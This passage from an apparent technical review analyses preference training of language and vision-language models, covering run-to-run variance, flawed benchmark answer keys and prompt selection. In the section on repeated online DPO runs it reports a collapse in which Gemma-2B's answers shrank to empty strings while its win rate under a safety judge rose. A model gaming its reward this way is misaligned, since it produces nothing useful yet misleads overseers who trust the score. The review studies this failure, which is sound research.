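| GPT-5 mini | 15.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 16.00 |

The weakest model produced by far the best training data. This is strong evidence that it matters which model writes the responses, even when the data stays fixed during training. Unlike the ablation by Yu, Xu and colleagues, this comparison changes the model that writes both the chosen and rejected responses, so the benefit could come from either. Rejected responses from a stronger model probably contain fewer errors, and few of the errors that LLaVA tends to make.

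The hints contributed less. Without them, the model's own responses still lowered the average to 7.14, though this setup used a judge ten times the model's size.

Much of this success may be specific to LLaVA-1.5. Nam and Jeong also applied ViPSy to four more recent models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. Their averages started between 6.7 and 11.5, and training reduced these averages by 12 to 25%, compared with 85% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

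## How much results vary from run to run

Most of the scores in the previous sections come from one training run per method, so some of the differences between methods may be due to chance. Chance may also explain why some mixed-DPO scores fall slightly outside the range between offline and online DPO. Amirloo and colleagues attribute these scores to the randomness of online sampling, but they report no repeated runs, so their explanation is untested.

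### How far the mixed scores fall outside the range

The table shows how far each mixed-DPO score lies above (+) or below (−) the range set by offline and online DPO.

| Test | POVID | RLHF-V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| POPE | within | +0.17 |
| MMHal-Bench, original | −0.05 | −0.16 |
| MMHal-Bench, image-judged | +0.03 | −0.10 |
| Object recall | +1.05 | within |
| LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild | +0.14 | within |
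| MM-Vet | within | +0.09 |
| TextVQA | +0.05 | +0.12 |
| GQA | +0.16 | +0.05 |

Twelve of the 16 mixed scores fall outside the range between the offline and online scores, which is close to the number expected by chance if all three methods were equally good. Each method would then be equally likely to come in the middle, so the mixed score would fall outside the other two in two-thirds of cases, or about 11 of 16. The methods aren't equally good on every test, but on some tests the offline and online scores are nearly the same. On the image-judged MMHal-Bench with RLHF-V, they are only 0.01 apart, so the mixed score was unlikely to fall between them.

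The exception is object recall on POVID, where the offline and online scores are five points apart and mixed DPO still beat the better one by a point. This could come from chance in online sampling, the search for good settings, or a real benefit from combining the two kinds of data. On tests that a language model grades, the grading also adds randomness.

### One model with two scores

LLaVA 1.6-7B's scores before preference training should not depend on the training method, but its LLaVA-Bench score is 80.85 in one of Amirloo and colleagues' tables and 78.96 in another. Its score is 2.95 or 3.06 on the original MMHal-Bench, and 2.75 or 2.71 on the image-judged version. Language models grade all three tests. The two tables agree to within 0.01 on POPE and GQA, which have fixed answers. TextVQA also has fixed answers, but its two scores differ by 0.63. The lower score matches the GQA score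 next to it, so it may be a copying error.

The mismatch changes the size of the reported gains. Online DPO on POVID raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 1.8 points over the higher baseline, or 3.7 over the lower one. The baselines themselves differ by 1.9 points, slightly more than the smaller gain.

Two trained models also have two LLaVA-Bench scores each, although their other scores match to within 0.01. Offline DPO on POVID scored 78.63 or 78.05. Offline DPO on VLFeedback, a set of 80,000 examples in which GPT-4V ranked responses from 12 models, including its own, scored 90.75 or 90.55. If all three discrepancies come from grading the same model twice, the standard deviation is about 0.8 points for a single LLaVA-Bench score and about 1.1 for the difference between two models' scores. Three pairs give only a rough estimate, and a change of grader or test code could also have caused the discrepancies.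 Even so, mixed DPO's lead of 0.14 on this test is small enough to be chance. The four-point gap between offline and online DPO on POVID is harder to attribute to chance.

If the grades on MMHal-Bench's 96 questions have a standard deviation of 2, the average has a standard error of 0.2, which is more than mixed DPO ever falls outside the range. The error in a comparison between models is somewhat smaller, because they all answer the same questions.

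### Tuning and real interaction

Reporting the best result from a search over training settings, as Amirloo and colleagues did for each method, favours lucky runs. Suppose ten settings are equally good and repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of ten runs will then score about 0.8 points above the true average. Searching more settings for one method would inflate its best score further. The inflation on any one test would be smaller if the researchers chose the best run using all eight tests together.

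Mixing could also have a real effect on object recall. Using fewer stored pairs doesn't explain the high score, because offline recall was lower with 5,000 POVID pairs (71.8%) than with all 17,000 (73.5%). Perhaps training on the stored answers makes the policy mention more objects, while training on the fresh pairs preserves a style detailed enough to include them. If so, mixed DPO would beat both online and offline DPO in most repeated runs.

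### Repeated runs of online DPO

Oh and colleagues provide some of the best data on how much online DPO varies from run to run. They compared random and active selection of prompts and pairs, as described earlier, using three seeds for every combination of model, judge and selection method.

The models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Each began with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from 10,000 examples about harmlessness, helpfulness or general instructions. The general instruction examples came from the UltraFeedback dataset. Online DPO then ran for 625 steps. The judges included DeBERTa, a small and deliberately weak reward model, Skywork, a strong one with 8 billion parameters, and models from the GPT-5 family. Beaver, another reward model, was trained to judge safety.

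Oh and colleagues measured how often the judge preferred the trained policy's responses to those of the fine-tuned starting model. The same judge had labelled the training pairs, so a high win rate could just mean that the policy had learned to match that judge's preferences. As a check, they measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of that change, in percentage points, over the three seeds for random selection.

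| Prompts and judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | −1.25 ± 1.61 | 0.02 ± 0.85 | −9.55 ± 15.90 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | −11.54 ± 16.03 | −5.33 ± 1.50 | −12.35 ± 14.08 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | 0.20 ± 0.12 | 1.18 ± 0.14 | 0.30 ± 0.56 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 0.06 ± 0.24 | 0.48 ± 0.30 | 0.33 ± 0.10 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | 1.11 ± 0.57 | 0.85 ± 0.51 | 1.20 ± 0.70 |
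| UltraFeedback, Skywork | −10.44 ± 17.88 | −9.44 ± 15.78 | −9.63 ± 17.11 |

A judge that gives stable training on one set of prompts may not do so on another. On the harmlessness prompts, Gemma-2B's accuracy changed by −9.55 ± 15.90 points with Beaver, the weaker judge, but by only 0.30 ± 0.56 with Skywork, the stronger one. On UltraFeedback, the spreads were small with the weaker judge and 16 to 18 points with the stronger one.

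Two runs that each lost about 0.4 points and one that lost about 28 would produce a mean and standard deviation of −9.55 ± 15.90, so a figure like this doesn't describe a typical run. Oh and colleagues attribute the large spreads to individual seeds that collapsed. The large spreads in the UltraFeedback row are consistent with this, with two nearly unchanged runs and one that lost 28 to 31 points.

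In one collapse, Gemma-2B's responses to harmlessness prompts shrank from an average of 206 characters before training to 97 after 100 steps, 59 after 200 and 4 after 300. From step 500 onwards, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the policy's win rate under Beaver had risen from 50% to over 70%. An empty response can't cause harm, so Beaver presumably scored it above many real answers. Online sampling can reinforce this pattern, because once short responses win, the next batch contains more of them. Llama-3.2-3B failed differently under DeBERTa, answering a question about what naphthalene does with a remark about an election.

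Active selection rarely helped, although it takes more computation. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of prompts, model and judge.

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may at least reduce the variance in fragile cases. It had no large collapses on the harmlessness prompts but three on UltraFeedback. Across all 27 combinations, the spread in accuracy exceeded ten points in six cases with random selection and three with active selection. If each case reflects one collapsed run, the difference is 6 of 81 runs against 3 of 81, which could easily be due to chance.

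The spread between runs ranged from about 0.1 to 18 points with the same training loop, so online sampling alone doesn't determine it. The study had no offline runs, so it can't show whether online training varies more than offline training.

### Does online training vary more than offline training?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, come closer to answering this. They trained models on survey questions with answers typical of Democrats and Republicans, mixed in eleven proportions, and measured how often each model sided with the Democratic majority. Every training sequence began with supervised fine-tuning. DPO used fixed pairs, while GRPO sampled answers from the current policy. They repeated every run with three seeds, and the table gives the typical standard deviation between seeds, in percentage points.

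| Training after fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Offline DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| GRPO | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Offline DPO, then GRPO | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| GRPO, then offline DPO | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

GRPO's results varied far more than offline DPO's on two of the three models and about as much on Llama. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest sampling during training as one possible reason, since different seeds lead to different answers and rewards. But the two methods also have different losses, and the models only had to choose a numbered option, so the result may not apply to online DPO on long responses. In the last row, OLMo had its largest spread when offline DPO followed GRPO, which shows that an offline stage can also inherit variation from an earlier stage.

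*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (Kalisz, Simons and colleagues, 2026) used the DPO loss for both online and offline training and ran five seeds, but with a model that predicts protein structures. With 1,000 scored samples, the structures from online DPO had an average similarity to the true structure of 0.708 on a scale from 0 to 1. Offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 regardless of the number of samples. The paper shows the spread between seeds only as error bars in a chart. The online arm also reset its reference model at every epoch, so fresh samples may not account for the whole difference in averages.

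Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments, described earlier, used three seeds for both online and offline training. The averages favour online training, but three runs are too few to estimate the spread well. If results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation measured from three runs extends from about half the measured value to six times it.

Sources of randomness other than online sampling can have small or large effects, so offline training can also vary enough to matter. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points over three seeds, which changed the order of the data and pairs and the starting values of one added layer. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seeds changed only the data order and LoRA's starting values, and the final model answered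 without random sampling. The variation between training runs was still about twice the error usually quoted to account for the limited number of test questions.

Results from reinforcement learning that samples as it trains can vary enough between runs to reverse a conclusion. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each, and measures how strongly the model's behaviour depends on its reasoning. The accuracy reward gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, while the faithfulness reward gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The faithfulness reward scored higher on the first two seeds and lower on the third, so a comparison using only one seed could have favoured either reward.

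Variation between runs also depends on the starting model. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, compared preference training before and after distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Preference training gave better results with less variance when it came first, while the model could still produce the rare responses that distillation tends to remove.

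The standard errors that Lanchantin and colleagues give for their maths results measure how much each trained model's answers vary, not how much results would vary if the training were repeated. The "50 random seeds" behind them are 50 answers that each trained model wrote to every problem.

Fluctuation within a run is also different from variation between runs, since training can fluctuate a great deal and still end near the same score with every seed, or progress smoothly to a different score with each one. In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025), the rewards of a model trained online fluctuated substantially, while those of an offline version rose steadily. But Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, found that rewards were more stable in online training on another task.

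### Online training can make responses more alike

*Diverse Preference Optimization* also measured how varied the trained models' responses were. The models had to invent a person, giving a first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. The reward depended only on whether the format was correct, so it favoured no particular name. Even before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose "Astrid" more than 10% of the time.

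The researchers sampled 10,000 responses from each model and divided the number of different names, cities or occupations by the number of correctly formatted responses. The three ratios averaged 24.1% for the untrained model, 20.4% after offline DPO and 8.5% after online DPO.

The first of these figures isn't comparable with the others. Only 46% of the untrained model's responses had the correct format, compared with over 99% after either kind of training, and the ratio tends to fall as the number of responses grows. The untrained model gave about 1,100 different values per attribute, offline DPO about 2,000 and online DPO about 850, so offline DPO may not have reduced variety. Of the two trained models, the online one did give less varied responses, but this was measured on a single prompt.

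The likely cause is a feedback loop. As the policy's responses become more alike, so do the responses it trains on. Changing how the pairs are built can reverse the effect. When the researchers labelled rare valid responses as preferred and common ones as rejected, online training raised the average ratio to as much as 54.1%.

If online training reduces the variety of a policy's answers, results could vary more from run to run. For example, if two answers are equally good and training settles on one of them, each policy will answer consistently, but two policies trained with different seeds will end up with different answers half of the time.

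### Errors that repetition doesn't remove

Averaging over more runs reduces noise but does not correct errors in the tests. About a fifth of the POPE failures that Amirloo and colleagues checked had an incorrect or disputable answer key. If that share holds for all of the untrained model's failures, such cases account for about 2.7 points of its score, more than the 1.6-point gap between offline and online DPO on POVID. Every run is scored against the same answer key, so repeating the training would not reveal the problem.

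Researchers have corrected POPE at least twice. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) introduced POPE-R, which corrects wrong labels, such as a plate marked as a bowl, and removes questions that even people find hard to answer, such as whether a table with only a bag on it is a dining table. In 2025, Neuhaus and Hein published the relabelled version described earlier.

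Their results include three versions of LLaVA 1.6, built on the language models Vicuna, Mistral and Llama. Amirloo and colleagues used the Vicuna version. The results are F1 scores, which combine how many of the objects present a model finds with how often its "yes" answers are right. With the original answer key, the Llama and Mistral versions both scored 89.3% and the Vicuna version scored 88.8%. With the corrected key, the Vicuna and Mistral versions both scored 91.1% and the Llama version scored 89.8%. A lead of half a point on POPE can therefore come from the answer key.

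MMHal-Bench has a similar problem. Amirloo and colleagues compared two models' responses by hand and disagreed with the original test's grade in 21 of 96 cases. GPT-4, the grader, had penalised correct detail and accepted some hallucinations. If its mistakes consistently favour one style of response, averaging over more runs will make the score more precise but won't remove the bias.

### An experiment that would test the explanation

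Testing Amirloo and colleagues' explanation would require repeated runs of all three methods:

1. Choose the training settings for each method in preliminary runs, then fix them. This removes the bonus from reporting the best of many runs.
2. Train offline, online and mixed DPO many times from the same starting model, using the same list of seeds for each.
3. Save the response pairs from one online run and train on them again, in the same order, with new starting values for LoRA. The spread between these runs shows how much variation remains when the responses don't change.
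4. Grade every final model several times on the tests that use a language model as the grader, and use corrected answer keys where they exist.

If online sampling causes the odd scores, some mixed runs will fall outside the range, but their average will lie inside it. The online runs will also vary more than both the offline runs and the runs on saved responses. If mixing really improves scores, the average of the mixed runs will lie outside the range. If grading causes the odd scores, one model's scores will vary as much across repeated gradings as scores vary between models.

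The contribution of grading can be subtracted. If each model is graded $m$ times, then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{observed}} = \sigma^2_{\text{training}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{grading}}}{m}.$$

With one grading per model, an observed standard deviation of 1.0 and a grading standard deviation of 0.8 would leave 0.6 for training.

Comparisons of averages are more precise when the models share seeds. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains models to describe neural activations in words, compares each DPO model with the fine-tuned model from the same seed. Over five seeds, DPO raised one score by 0.089 on average, and the standard deviation of that gain was 0.010.

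The number of runs needed depends on the question. If object recall has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, five runs per method would probably be enough to tell whether mixed DPO's one-point lead is real. If online training has twice the standard deviation of offline training, about 18 runs per method would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Confirming the 0.14-point lead on LLaVA-Bench could take about 500 runs per method if its scores have a standard deviation of 0.8.

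Researchers should count collapsed runs separately, since one can dominate both the average and the standard deviation. Collapses are also easy to miss. If a method collapses in one run out of ten on average, an experiment with three seeds will include no collapsed run 73% of the time.

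## Experiments that change the prompts and images

Most of the experiments so far kept the prompts fixed and changed the responses, the loss or the seed. Others changed the prompts or images, which matter more in online training because it uses nothing else from a preference dataset.

### Why prompts matter more online

The choice of prompts limits which errors online training can correct, because an online annotator can correct an error only when the policy makes it. In POVID, by contrast, GPT-4V could add fishing poles to a caption whether or not the policy would ever have invented them. If every prompt asks for a caption of an outdoor photograph, the policy will seldom miscount coins or misread a menu, so online training will do little to correct those errors. How often the policy makes errors also matters. By the earlier calculation, prompts on which it hallucinates half the time give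 almost three times as many useful pairs as prompts on which it hallucinates 10% of the time.

### Two online runs with different prompts

Amirloo and colleagues ran online DPO on POVID and on RLHF-V, using the same starting model and annotator but different prompts. The table shows how each score changed from the untrained model's.

| Test | POVID prompts | RLHF-V prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| POPE | +0.09 | −1.00 |
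| MMHal-Bench, original | −0.07 | +0.15 |
| MMHal-Bench, image-judged | +0.19 | +0.52 |
| Object recall | +0.32 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild | +1.76 | −1.19 |
| MM-Vet | −0.68 | −2.93 |
| TextVQA | +0.03 | +0.09 |
| GQA | +0.08 | −0.18 |

RLHF-V's prompts reduced hallucination more on both versions of MMHal-Bench but lowered scores on POPE, LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet. The paper gives two baseline scores for LLaVA-Bench, and the RLHF-V run scored below the higher one but 0.7 points above the lower one. The gap between the runs is about three points whichever baseline is used.

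Comparing these gaps with those from offline training on the two full datasets shows roughly how much the prompts and images contribute. When only the prompts and images differed, the gap between the models fell from 4.2 points to 1.1 on POPE, from 8.1 to 3.0 on LLaVA-Bench and from 9.2 to 0.3 on object recall, so most of the difference between the datasets on these tests seems to come from their responses. The gap shrank less on MM-Vet, from 3.4 to 2.3, and grew on the image-judged MMHal-Bench, from 0.19 to 0.33.

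The remaining gaps could be partly due to chance, because each comes from a single pair of runs. When Amirloo and colleagues cut RLHF-V from 5,700 examples to a random 5,000 for offline training, the MM-Vet score rose by 2.6 points and the LLaVA-Bench score by 1.5. The kind of prompt stayed the same, but the change in the MM-Vet score was larger than the gap between the two online runs.

### What else differed between the runs

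The prompt sets differ in several ways at once:

- POVID has 17,000 prompts and RLHF-V has 5,700. With the same batch size and number of epochs, the POVID run would make about three times as many updates.
- POVID's images all come from COCO, which also supplies the images for object recall and the usual version of POPE. The version of RLHF-V in this experiment has images from various sources.
- The policy had already trained on answers to POVID's prompts during fine-tuning, whereas RLHF-V's prompts come from other collections.

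The learning rate and number of epochs may also differ, because of the search for the best settings.

POVID's larger size probably doesn't explain its better scores on LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet. In offline training, cutting POVID to 5,000 pairs raised scores on these benchmarks by 3.8 and 2.8 points. If size has the same effect in online training, the larger set should have done worse.

Familiarity could matter because a policy that has trained on an answer may partly repeat it from memory. Its two responses would then be more alike, and the annotator would have less reason to prefer one. This might explain why the POVID run stayed closer to the untrained model on most tests, but Amirloo and colleagues did not measure how similar the responses were.

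### Reinforcement learning on POVID's prompts

Amirloo and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs further support the importance of prompts. They trained a reward model on VLFeedback, then used it to train the policy on POVID's prompts with PPO or RLOO. RLOO samples several responses to each prompt (four in these runs) and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. Neither algorithm uses POVID's chosen and rejected responses.

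These runs should resemble offline DPO on POVID if the prompts determine the outcome, and offline DPO on VLFeedback if the preference data does. The table again shows changes from the untrained model.

| Test | PPO | RLOO | Offline DPO on POVID | Offline DPO on VLFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POPE | +1.14 | +0.77 | +1.69 | −4.56 |
| MMHal-Bench, original | +0.07 | −0.01 | +0.21 | +0.01 |
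| MMHal-Bench, image-judged | +0.34 | −0.03 | +0.32 | +0.24 |
| Object recall | −0.94 | −3.56 | +5.35 | −1.46 |
| LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild | −0.68 | −2.13 | −2.80 | +9.70 |
| MM-Vet | −3.43 | −1.69 | −3.34 | −0.09 |
| TextVQA | −0.95 | −1.26 | −0.29 | −1.92 |
| GQA | −0.19 | −0.51 | −0.11 | −1.69 |

PPO followed the POVID pattern, with some improvement on POPE and both versions of MMHal-Bench and some decline on the four tests of general ability. The paper reports the same pattern for RLOO, but RLOO scored slightly below the untrained model on both versions of MMHal-Bench.

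The paper's summary also leaves out object recall, which rose by more than five points after offline DPO on POVID but fell in both reinforcement learning runs. This difference supports the earlier suspicion that the offline gain came from POVID's chosen answers.

The evidence that the prompts matter therefore comes mainly from POPE and LLaVA-Bench, where POVID and VLFeedback moved scores in opposite directions and both reinforcement learning runs moved them in the same direction as POVID. But VLFeedback's responses could also explain the LLaVA-Bench result. About 37% of them come from GPT-4V, and Amirloo and colleagues think that learning from such strong responses helped VLFeedback's score. The reinforcement learning runs never trained on those responses, so they might have missed that gain with any prompts. The paper doesn't include a run with the same reward model on VLFeedback's own prompts,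 which would show whether the prompts caused the difference.

The same prompts can also give quite different results. Online DPO and PPO both used POVID's prompts, but their scores differ by 1.1 points on POPE, 2.4 on LLaVA-Bench and 2.8 on MM-Vet. The two online DPO runs with different prompts differ by 1.1, 3.0 and 2.3 points on the same benchmarks. This suggests that changing the prompts affects scores about as much as changing the judge and the algorithm together.

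The reward model may have limited both algorithms. It picked the labelled winner in 82% of held-out VLFeedback pairs and 76% of POVID pairs, but in only 53% of RLHF-V pairs, barely better than guessing. Policies that received higher rewards during training did not score higher on the tests. Runs with a larger $\beta$, which stayed closer to the starting model, did better, which is a typical sign of over-optimisation.

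### New prompts and familiar ones

In an offline experiment, Amirloo and colleagues kept dataset size constant by building two sets of 5,000 pairs from VLFeedback. One set drew on all nine of VLFeedback's source datasets, and the other used only prompts from LLaVA's fine-tuning data. In both, the chosen response was the highest-ranked one available, and GPT-4 inserted realistic errors into it to make the rejected response.

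| Prompts | POPE | MMHal-Bench, image-judged | Object recall | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 86.40 | 2.75 | 68.13 | 80.85 | 43.94 |
| From nine datasets | 85.59 | 3.33 | 68.66 | 86.65 | 37.98 |
| From fine-tuning data | 87.63 | 2.96 | 70.44 | 86.55 | 41.47 |

The researchers conclude that new prompts bring no substantial benefit. This is reasonable for most of the tests, but the model trained on diverse prompts scores clearly higher on the image-judged MMHal-Bench. The researchers suggest that the model trained on familiar prompts may have scored lower there because it wrote longer answers, as its higher object recall would indicate.

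In both the offline and online comparisons, familiar prompts gave higher scores on POPE (by 2.0 points offline and 1.1 online) and MM-Vet (by 3.5 and 2.3), but lower scores on the image-judged MMHal-Bench (by 0.37 and 0.33). Because these differences appeared with different datasets, responses and kinds of training, they are less likely to be due to chance than if only one comparison had shown them. But the familiar prompts, which come from fine-tuning, were paired with COCO images in both comparisons, so the images could have caused the differences instead of the policy's familiarity with the prompts.

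The prompts also mattered more than which model wrote the chosen responses, except on LLaVA-Bench. With the familiar prompts, Amirloo and colleagues tried chosen responses from a mixture of models, from GPT-4V alone and from LLaVA alone. POPE varied by 0.9 points, MM-Vet by 2.0 and the image-judged MMHal-Bench by 0.06, all less than when the prompts changed. LLaVA-Bench varied by 2.1 points when the source of the responses changed and by only 0.1 when the prompts changed. LLaVA's responses gave the highest score, although LLaVA was the weaker model.

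### Preference variance

These experiments compare whole datasets. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) score each prompt by its preference variance, which is meant to predict how much DPO can learn from that prompt. Preference variance is high when some of the policy's responses to a prompt are clearly better than others.

Let $p(y,y')$ be the probability that response $y$ beats response $y'$. If the policy writes both, each is equally likely to come first, so the average of $p$ is always one half, and

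$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(p(y,y')-\tfrac12\big)^2\Big].$$

The value is 0 if no response is preferable to any other and approaches 0.25 if every comparison has a near-certain winner. In practice, the researchers sample five responses from the starting policy, score them with a separate reward model and calculate $p$ by applying $\sigma$ to the difference in reward.

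Suppose half of the responses to a prompt have a reward of 3 and the other half have 0. Two sampled responses differ in reward half the time, and the probability $p$ that the first is preferred is then 0.95 or 0.05, so the preference variance is $0.5 \times 0.45^2$, or about 0.10. If only 10% of the responses have a reward of 0, the two differ 18% of the time and the variance falls to about 0.04. If half have a reward of 3 and half have 2.8, the variance is only about 0.001, because the better response is preferred only about 55% of the time.

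Five samples give a rough estimate of a prompt's variance. If the policy gives a bad response 10% of the time, all five samples will be good in 59% of cases. The prompt will then seem to have no variance, although the policy still has an error to correct.

### What the gradient bound proves

Guo, Li and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most

$$C(x,\theta)\,\mathrm{PVar}_\theta(x)^{1/3},$$

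where $C$ depends on $\beta$, the response length and how sensitive the model's outputs are to its weights. Here $\mathrm{PVar}_\theta$ uses the policy's own implicit rewards instead of a separate reward model. The proof divides pairs into those with $p$ within a distance $c$ of one half and the rest. Pairs near one half contribute at most an amount proportional to $c$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the rest make up at most a fraction $\mathrm{PVar}_\theta/c^2$ of all pairs. Choosing $c$ to make the total as small as possible gives the cube root.

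The bound is an upper limit, so a high variance doesn't guarantee a large gradient. A thousandfold drop in variance lowers the bound only tenfold.

More seriously, the proof treats the chosen and rejected responses as two independent samples and leaves out the annotator's decision. At the first training step, every implicit reward is zero, so $p_\theta$ is one half for every pair and the bound is zero, which, taken literally, would mean that DPO could never start.

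Putting the annotator back in repairs the argument. If $p^*(y,y')$ is the probability that the annotator prefers $y$, the average gradient for a prompt is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(p^*(y,y')-p_\theta(y,y')\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

At the first step $p_\theta$ is one half, so the gradient is small if the annotator is nearly indifferent between the responses in every pair. The practical measure uses a separate reward model to estimate this indifference, which justifies the measure better than the theorem does. The formula also shows that once $p_\theta$ matches $p^*$, the policy has nothing more to learn from the prompt, however high its variance was at the start.

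Another theorem links the practical measure to later training by adding error terms to the variance. One term is six times the total variation distance, which measures from 0 to 1 how far the distribution of response pairs has moved since the start. A distance of 0.05 would add 0.3, more than the largest possible variance, so the theorem is of little use once the policy has changed noticeably.

The experiments also differ from both versions of the theory because they always count the higher-scoring response as the winner, which makes $p^*$ effectively 0 or 1 even when the scores are nearly equal. Low-variance prompts therefore still produce full-sized updates, but trivial score differences determine their direction. This may explain better than small gradients why such prompts are less useful.

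### Do high-variance prompts train a better model?

Guo, Li and colleagues ranked the prompts in two sets by preference variance and trained with DPO on the top half, the bottom half or a random half. The starting policy generated all the response pairs before training. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates in per cent.

| Model and prompts | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
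| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The top half came first every time, beating random choice by 0.2 to 3.4 points. The paper gives a typical standard error of one to two points, so several of these leads could individually be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain why the top half led every time.

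Selecting prompts by preference variance also beat a simpler rule that keeps the prompts with the largest gap between any two responses. The lead was 0.4 to 2.1 points across all six combinations of two datasets and three reward models. On both datasets it was largest with the middle-sized reward model, which doesn't support the researchers' claim that the advantage grew when the reward model was small and unreliable.

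Their most striking result comes from UltraFeedback's original response pairs. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. The ordinary win rate was 37.0%, compared with 36.5% at the full run's best checkpoint. (The paper calls UltraFeedback's labels human annotations, but GPT-4 produced them.)

The half-point lead in the ordinary win rate is well within the standard error. A more important limitation is that no run used a random 10% of the data. Both runs lasted two epochs, so the full run made ten times as many updates, and its win rate had stopped improving after about 64% of the data. A small random subset might have done nearly as well. The result shows that most of the dataset was unnecessary, but not how much selecting by preference variance helped.

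Choosing the prompts also takes compute, since scoring roughly 60,000 prompts with five samples each means generating about 300,000 responses. Selecting prompts this way is worthwhile if people must then label the selected pairs, but it saves less work if the same reward model will label them.

### Why random selection did as well in online training

Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from selecting prompts and pairs in online DPO. The two findings are compatible because the tests selected for different things at different times.

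The active method in Oh and colleagues' test picks prompts with high entropy, meaning that the policy gives low probability to its own responses. Entropy measures variety in wording rather than the variety in quality that preference variance measures, so a request for a poem has high entropy even if every poem is equally good. The entropy estimate also sums log-probabilities over each response without dividing by its length, so it favours prompts with long answers. The method then picks pairs by implicit reward, which reflects what the policy has already learned and may miss what it could still learn from the annotator.

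Guo, Li and colleagues selected their prompts once, before training on fixed pairs. In Oh and colleagues' runs, both the random and the active method used fresh responses from the current policy. Those responses may already have been informative enough to leave the active method little room to improve on the random one.

Neither experiment shows whether choosing prompts by preference variance would help online DPO. A test would need to re-estimate the variance as the policy changes, and compare the chosen prompts with random ones using the same total compute, including the compute for the extra samples.

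### Are easy, medium or hard prompts best?

Other researchers select prompts by difficulty. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) sample ten responses to each prompt from the policy and treat prompts with a low average reward as hard. They then train with DPO on the best and worst of five responses sampled before training.

They compared the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback's prompts with three random sets of the same size from the other three quarters. These are the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates:

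| Model | No training | Hardest quarter | Three sets of easier prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.6, 28.2, 30.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.8, 28.3, 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.6, 34.5, 35.3 |

The three draws also show how much scores can vary between samples of similar prompts. For Tülu, the scores spanned 2.7 points, but even the lowest was well above the score for hard prompts. For Llama, the strongest of the three models, hard prompts worked almost as well as the others. Avoiding hard prompts may therefore matter little for more capable models.

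Training only on the easiest 30% raised Tülu's AlpacaEval win rate to 38.9%, compared with 34.4% for the full set and 33.5% for a random 30%. The researchers tried several shares between 10% and 50% for Tülu, and 30% did best on this same test. On Arena-Hard, the lead over the full set was smaller, at 1.3 points for Tülu and 1.9 for Mistral.

A natural explanation is that the policy rarely writes a good answer to a hard prompt, so even the chosen response is poor. Xiao, Kim and colleagues tested this by taking the chosen response from 20 samples instead of five, or from the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Neither change clearly improved on ordinary training, and one run with the larger model's responses fell to 26.1%. They conclude that the model's capacity is the limit, but the 26.1% result could also reflect the difficulty of learning from another model's responses.

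Work on reinforcement learning with checkable answers recommends problems of medium difficulty instead. If a policy fails a problem with probability $d$, the variance of a right-or-wrong reward is $d(1-d)$, which is highest at $d = 0.5$. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) therefore fills each batch with the problems whose estimated accuracy is closest to 50%. *DARE* (2026) draws problems with probability proportional to $[d(1-d)]^{\kappa/2}$, so easy and hard ones still appear but less often. With $\kappa = 2$, a problem that the policy fails 10% of the time is drawn about a third as often as one it fails half the time. Keeping some easy problems reduces the risk that the policy loses the ability to solve them.

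The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. A very easy problem gives no contrast between answers when they are graded only as right or wrong. But if a reward model scores open-ended answers, a prompt with a high average reward can still produce a wide range of scores. A prompt can therefore be both easy and informative, because average reward and preference variance measure different things.

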